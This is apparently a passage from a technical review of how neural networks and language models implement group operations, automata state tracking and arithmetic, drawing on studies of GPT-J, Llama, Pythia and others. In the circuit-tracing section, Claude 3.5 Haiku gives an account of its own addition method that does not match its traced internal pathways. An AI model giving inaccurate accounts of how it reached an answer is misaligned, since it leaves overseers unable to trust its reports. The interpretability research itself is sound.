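A more direct test suggests that the network does not rely on associativity, although these results might suggest that it does. When associativity was enough to derive the answer from earlier products, the network was right about 60 per cent of the time with 50 products in the sequence and 40 per cent with 200. On quasigroup sequences where cancellation left only one possible answer, accuracy reached 100 per cent at around 50 products. The overall score for quasigroups is therefore low because cancellation often leaves more than one possible answer. The semigroup score is harder to explain, because a finite semigroup in which cancellation always works is a group.

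### Reading a flat spectrum

If an analyst projects a network's weights onto the blocks of a group and finds only chance levels, the network may have memorised its examples, the analyst may have chosen the wrong group or labelling, or the table may not come from a group. Accuracy on unseen products helps distinguish these cases.

| Case | Accuracy on unseen products | Block shares |
|---|---|---|
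| Group operation, memorised | Low | Near chance in the correct group's blocks |
| Table containing a group, such as multiplication with a zero | High if learned | Near chance in the listed order, concentrated after separating the zero and relabelling |
| Associative operation with a radical | High if learned | Part of the weights lies outside every irrep |
| No group behind the table | High or low | Near chance for any unrelated group |

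The first row follows from the earlier calculation for a neuron that responds to a single element. Nguyen's transformer provides the evidence for relabelling. The last two rows are predictions from the algebra, and the experiments on non-group tables did not test them.

An analyst with the whole table can avoid some of this guesswork by using a computer to check every triple for associativity and every element for an inverse. For 120 elements, there are fewer than two million triples. These checks alone would miss that subtraction is addition with the second input negated, so the analyst also has to allow for relabelling each input separately.

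### Decomposing automata

Every algebra has a structure tensor and every table has a tensor rank, but neither describes an algorithm in steps. Krohn and Rhodes gave an alternative for associative operations that does not require semisimplicity. They proved in 1965 that every finite monoid can be built from copies of a memory cell called the flip-flop and simple groups, which have no normal subgroups except the trivial one and themselves. The components form a cascade, in which each one receives only the input and the states of the components before it. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) describes the flip-flop as the monoid $\{1, a, b\}$, where $a$ and $b$ write two different values, 1 leaves the cell unchanged, and the product of two writes is the later one.

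Irreps don't help with the flip-flop, whose only function is to remember which of $a$ and $b$ came last, because every irrep gives $a$ and $b$ the same matrix. In the flip-flop's algebra, $(a-b)^2 = a - b - a + b = 0$, and $a - b$ spans the radical, which every irrep sends to zero.

A cascade of two switches tracks the running product in the monoid $\{1, a, 0\}$. Each switch can turn on but never off. The first turns on when $a$ or 0 arrives. The second turns on when 0 arrives, or when $a$ arrives and the first is already on. The product so far is 1 when both are off, $a$ when only the first is on, and 0 when both are on. The second switch depends on the first, but the first does not depend on the second. The matrix of $a$ has the same one-way dependence because it moves the second coordinate into the first but not the reverse, so the invariant line has no invariant complement.

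*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash et al., 2022) uses the theorem to study how transformers track the state of a machine over a sequence of $T$ inputs. If the machine contains only solvable groups, which break down into cyclic groups of prime order, a transformer can track its state with a number of layers that does not depend on $T$. The construction uses counters for the cyclic groups and memory units for the flip-flops. $S_5$ is not solvable, and the known construction for machines that contain it needs about $\log T$ layers. Shallow transformers learned a wide variety of machines with standard training, but they did poorly on unfamiliar inputs such as longer sequences. The theorem shows that a solution made of counters and memory units exists, but a trained network with high accuracy may have learned a different one.

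*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses the decomposition to define four levels of difficulty. The lowest level uses only copies of $\{1, e\}$, the next allows flip-flops, the third adds cyclic groups of prime order, and the highest allows any finite monoid. When trained directly on these tasks, models with recurrent layers generalised fully to longer sequences on the lower three levels and to a limited extent on the highest. Transformers failed to generalise to longer sequences even on the lowest level, and on the highest they did not learn the task even at the training lengths.

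This ranking is unrelated to semisimplicity. Both $\{1, e\}$ and $\{1, a, 0\}$ are on the lowest level, although only the first splits completely into irreps. $S_5$ also splits completely, but it is on the highest level. An operation can therefore split into irreps even when an architecture cannot handle it over long sequences, and the same architecture can easily handle an operation that does not split.

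The standard components may also be the wrong ones for a transformer. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) points out that transformers may not be able to implement a flip-flop, so it uses a decomposition into smaller parts that different types of attention head can implement. Whether a transformer can implement a flip-flop depends on how one idealises the network. The hierarchy paper proves that one layer can do so if attention averages over the best-matching positions and numerical precision grows with the length of the sequence. For ordinary softmax attention with fixed precision, it gives a construction only for $\{1, e\}$.

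*"More Is Different" in Neural Circuits* (2026) also decomposes networks whose states can be listed. In small recurrent circuits modelled on biological ones, it separates the resets that correspond to stable states from the cyclic groups that correspond to lasting oscillations. Those circuits are specified by hand. To decompose a trained network with continuous activations, an analyst would first have to find a finite set of states that the network moves between, and the decomposition theorem does not supply one.

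## Arithmetic and permutation tracking in language models

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a short piece of text, and most learn addition in the process. Many models give every small number its own token, so the embedding has separate lists of weights for 36 and 37. An analyst can treat each coordinate of the embedding as a function of the number and look for key frequencies, as in the small networks. Researchers have done this mainly in models with public weights, such as GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama.

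### Why ordinary addition is not a finite-group task

The integers form an infinite group under addition, but a finite range of them, such as 0 to 99, is not a group because sums like 60 + 70 fall outside it. Part of integer addition is still cyclic, because the last digit of a sum is the sum of the inputs' last digits mod 10. Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the last digit and come from characters of $C_{10}$, while a wave with period 100 comes from a character of $C_{100}$.

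Suppose a model scored each candidate answer by adding four cosines with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 that all peak at the correct sum.

| Distance from the correct answer | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 1.12 | −0.05 | 3.81 | 4 |

A candidate that is off by 10 scores almost as high as the correct answer, and one that is off by 100 ties with it, so the model could not distinguish 8 from 108. Adding more characters of $C_{100}$ would not help, since they all repeat after 100 steps. The model also needs some measure of a number's size.

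If a language model stored a number itself as a linear coordinate, addition would act on that coordinate by a shear, which cannot be split into irreps. A code that combined waves with such a coordinate would therefore separate into irreps only in part. This is an inference from the algebra, not a finding of the language model studies.

A slow wave can also measure size if its period is longer than the largest possible sum. For example, sums up to 520 fit into $C_{521}$ without wrapping around, so Maschke's theorem applies to addition over a bounded range. But a wave with period 521 that peaks at the correct answer still has 0.99993 of its peak value at the adjacent integers, so it can indicate only the answer's rough size, and faster waves have to supply the exact digits.

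### Fourier features

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a fine-tuned version of GPT-2-XL divides the work in this way. The model has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. After further training on written questions about sums of two numbers up to 260, it answered 99.74 per cent of unseen questions correctly. Predictions read from layers 20 to 30 were mostly wrong but often within 10 of the correct sum.

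The team then took the Fourier transform of what each layer adds to the logits. The transform had peaks near periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, which are four of the five periods that $C_{10}$ allows (the other is 3.33). To test whether the model needs these components, the team removed either the fast components (periods of about 10 or less) or the slow ones from the outputs of the attention layers, the neuron layers or both.

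| Removed from | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Neuron layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the neuron layers, the model usually got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6. In the table, removing fast waves from the neuron layers appears to matter little unless they are also removed from the attention layers, so the two kinds of layer can partly compensate for each other.

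The waves came from the original training on text. GPT-2-XL developed no such peaks when it was trained from random weights on the sums alone, and it reached 94.4 per cent accuracy. GPT-2-small reached 54 per cent from random weights. When Zhou and colleagues gave it fixed embeddings from a pretrained model, it reached 100 per cent in all five runs.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) has since shown that peaks in an embedding's spectrum are weak evidence by themselves. Fu, Zhou and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They then trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same text and tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer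 scored 85. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored no better than chance, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

A simplified version of their counterexample shows how this can happen. Let the embedding of a two-digit number be the single value $r + Bm$, where $r$ is the last digit and $m$ the first. With $B = 0.01$, numbers with the same last digit lie close together, and a linear classifier can identify the last digit of every number. With $B = 10$, the embedding is the number itself, and a linear classifier can identify the last digit of at most 19 of the 100 numbers. The spectrum has the same power at period 10 and its harmonics in both cases, because that power measures how far apart the averages for the ten last digits are and doesn't depend on the spread around each average.

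The same warning applies to any projection onto irreps that leaves a large remainder. It mattered little for the small modular addition networks because the key irreps accounted for almost all the embedding weights. Fu and colleagues include the earlier work by Zhou and colleagues among the studies that inferred too much from spectra. But Zhou and colleagues also intervened on GPT-2-XL by removing the waves, so that result still stands.

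In the same experiments, when every number in the training text was replaced with a random one of the same overall frequency, the peaks remained but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. The useful structure therefore depends on more than how often each number appears. Models trained only on addition reliably developed circular embeddings when numbers were split into several tokens of three digits each. Each output token is then a sum mod 1000, so ordinary addition includes a finite-group task. When each number was a single token, whether the models developed circular embeddings depended on the optimiser.

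### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, added a linear coordinate to the periodic ones. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, without further training, on all 10,000 sums $a+b$ with $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right, respectively. They fitted the activations at the token for $a$ with nine functions: $a$ itself, and the cosine and sine with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and one circle together form a helix, so they call this combination of a line and four circles a generalised helix.

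To test the fit, they gave the model a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number's token with the fitted value for $a$, and measured how much the logit of $a + b$ rose. The table shows the results for GPT-J at the best layer.

| Replacement | Rise in the logit | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Actual activation for $a$ | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
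| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 82% |
| Main directions of variation | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial in $a$ | 3.09 | 37% |

The line adds only about 5 percentage points, but this test could hardly show how much it matters, because the circle with period 100 already gives each number from 0 to 99 its own position. Only the sums, which go up to 198, need more than that circle to have distinct positions.

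The helix for $a + b$ appears at the last token of the prompt, where its nine functions reproduce the activations better than 27 principal components do at some layers. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for $a$ and $b$ to that token. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. About 1 per cent of the neurons are enough to answer 80 per cent of the prompts. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves in $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, plus linear terms, preserves roughly three quarters of their performance.

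Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm, which adds angles. Their experiments show convincingly that GPT-J computes a helix for the sum, but they could not isolate the step that creates it. The pizza algorithm also ends with the sum's position on a circle, so finding that position doesn't show that the model multiplied cosines to compute it. The evidence is weaker for Llama, which they suspect uses additional algorithms because of its gated neurons. But these neurons multiply pairs of numbers, which should make the clock's products easier to compute.

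GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with the overlapping-wave account. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. A failure to carry would also produce answers that are 10 too low, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and these errors were not significantly more common in those sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore look for the fault in the later layers, where the model converts the helix into logits. Longer numbers seem to cause different errors. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises a model by Wen and colleagues in which ten-digit sums tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal over a digit boundary.

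A model that stored numbers only as positions on a line would need to place them very precisely. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number embeddings with an $R^2$ of 0.997, which over this range corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6. For sums below 100, adding positions along the line gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 per cent of the time.

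### Many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama3 models and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the models add, subtract, multiply and divide with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules that each cover some inputs. In Llama3-8B, for example, one neuron is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, but also those of about thirty wrong answers. Other neurons respond to different properties of the inputs or the result, and the correct answer ends up with the highest logit because the neurons' combined effect raises it the most.

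The researchers first identified the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic, which account for 96 per cent of the correct answer's normalised logit. For each operation, they then took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers and compared the prompts that activate each neuron with the prompts that each rule covers. They assigned a rule to a neuron if the overlap exceeded 60 per cent, and 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons received at least one rule. The 91 per cent figure depends on the list of rules, which they drew up after looking at the neurons.

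Removing neurons gives stronger evidence. Deleting all neurons with a given rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other prompts by less. Deleting neurons whose rules matched a particular prompt lowered accuracy much more than deleting the same number with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training tested.

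On prompts that Llama3-8B answered incorrectly, more of its rule neurons applied than on prompts it answered correctly, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support.

In 2025, circuit tracing produced a similar picture of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. This method replaces a model's neurons with the features of an auxiliary network and traces how those features influence one another on a single prompt. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, and another computes from the last digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which does not match the traced pathways.

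The feature for 6 + 9 is a small coset circuit. Numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 each form a coset of the multiples of 10, and together they determine the coset of the sum. The feature is also active in texts without a plus sign. For example, in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, it helps predict the year 1995, because the year before the journal's first volume ends in 9. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

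### One algorithm or many rules

The accounts overlap, since a neuron that responds to even numbers follows both a rule and a wave with period 2. Any rule about last digits is a sum of waves, because every function on $C_{10}$ is a sum of characters, so finding waves in such neurons doesn't show which account is right. Rules about ranges are more informative. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 does not fit waves with periods of 100 or less, because they would make it respond equally to results between 50 and 80. Explaining it requires the linear coordinate or a wave with a longer period.

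The accounts differ substantively on whether the model ever computes the sum as a single intermediate result. In the helix account, GPT-J has the whole sum at one token by about layer 19 and then reads it out. In the traced circuits of Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers, and separate pathways each support many candidate answers. Each account could be right about its own model. The helix account and the account based on neurons that follow partial rules, however, both describe GPT-J. They could both be true if those neurons build and read the helix.

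The percentages reported for the accounts do not settle this either, because they measure different things.

| Account | Model | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier features | GPT-2-XL, fine-tuned | Accuracy after removing all fast waves | 27% |
| Helix for $a$ | GPT-J | Share of the effect of the actual activation | 86% |
| Waves and lines in neurons | GPT-J | Performance preserved by the fitted inputs | About 75% |
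| Heuristics | Llama3-8B | Important neurons that match a rule | 91% |

A network that adds angles correctly but reads out the result with some noise would also make mistakes. Imperfect accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model uses heuristics rather than an algorithm, although Nikankin and colleagues contrast the models' errors with the robustness of a genuine algorithm.

Analysts of these models also lack several things that made the small networks tractable, starting with a complete table of inputs. The 10,000 two-digit sums cover one question format, but the journal example shows that the same features work in contexts nobody could list in advance.

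The task also does not reveal which group to use. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a peak at period 2 when they took the Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations for 360 numbers. The peak disappeared when they included one more number, because 361 is odd and has no frequency with period exactly 2. Even when a task is cyclic, its group may be the wrong choice. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that a Llama model handles cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition. For a cycle of twelve, the group's characters have periods such as 12, 6, 4 and 3, but the model's activations showed circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 on all the tasks. The researchers trained probes for these circles on addition alone and then used them to change the model's answers on the cyclic tasks, so the circles affect its output.

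The neurons are also less specialised than those in the $S_5$ networks, where each neuron had a single irrep. In GPT-J, the fit for one neuron can combine four periods and three quantities, and in Llama3-8B one neuron can follow several rules. Only about 45 per cent of the neurons that matter for one arithmetic operation are unique to it.

### Tracking a sequence of permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 permutations from $S_3$ or $S_5$. After each permutation, the model had to give the product so far. Unlike in the in-context algebra task, the group was known and each token always stood for the same permutation. There are still far too many possible sequences to test them all, with $6^{100}$ for $S_3$.

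Some of the trained models behaved as if they used associativity to multiply neighbouring pairs of permutations in a tree, which ideally takes seven layers for 100 permutations. The others first worked out whether the product was even or odd, then found the rest of the answer with a similar tree. Li and colleagues found no sign of a model that multiplied one permutation at a time. They also found none that tracked $S_3$ in a fixed number of layers, although a transformer can do so in principle.

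They distinguished the two groups of models by changing the first permutation of a sequence and then restoring the original activations for part of the sequence at one layer. In the models that compute parity first, restoring activations in the middle layers could recover the rest of the information about the product but leave its parity wrong. These models also have attention heads that attend mainly to odd permutations, as one would expect if they count them. The clearest such head in an $S_3$ model favoured odd permutations at 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3 per cent for the highest-scoring head in a model from the other group of models.

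Parity is the sign irrep, although Li and colleagues do not describe it that way. In the $S_3$ models that compute parity first, the six products lie at the corners of a triangular prism. One axis gives the parity, and each corner of the triangle corresponds to a pair of one even and one odd permutation. In one example, the pairs are {123, 213}, {312, 132} and {231, 321}. These are the left cosets of the subgroup that fixes object 3, so both permutations in a pair send object 3 to the same place.

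Every possible prism shows cosets, so this result is not evidence for the coset account. There are six ways to pair the three even permutations of $S_3$ with the three odd ones. Each of the three subgroups of order 2 gives one pairing through its left cosets and another through its right cosets, and these six pairings are all different. Once we subtract the mean, any function that is constant on the pairs also lies in the two-dimensional irrep, so every prism fits the irrep account as well.

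More alternatives are possible for $S_5$. In a Pythia model that computes parity first, the activations form four clusters according to the position of object 1, with positions 4 and 5 merged, and parity again has its own axis. Position and parity would correspond to the standard and sign irreps, the two that small $S_5$ networks most often learn. However, the position of object 1 and parity together separate the products into at most ten groups, and the model has to distinguish all 120 products. The projection shows only three dimensions, so the rest of the information must be elsewhere.

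Li and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient signs of each algorithm. The tests show which products a layer has available, but not whether it multiplies two of them by multiplying matrices, comparing cosets or doing something else.

Whether a model learned the plain tree or the parity algorithm depended on its architecture, its initial weights and the order of its training data. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn the plain tree if they had first trained on text, and the parity algorithm if they started from random weights. Models that used parity learned to compute it for the whole sequence before they learned the full product, much as the main $S_5$ network learned the sign irrep first. Training a model on parity beforehand made it more likely to learn the parity algorithm, while training it first to predict artificial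 documents made of $S_3$ elements grouped by topic always led to the plain tree. Models with the plain tree generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity models did. When a sequence was too long for a parity model to track the permutation, the model often still got the parity right.
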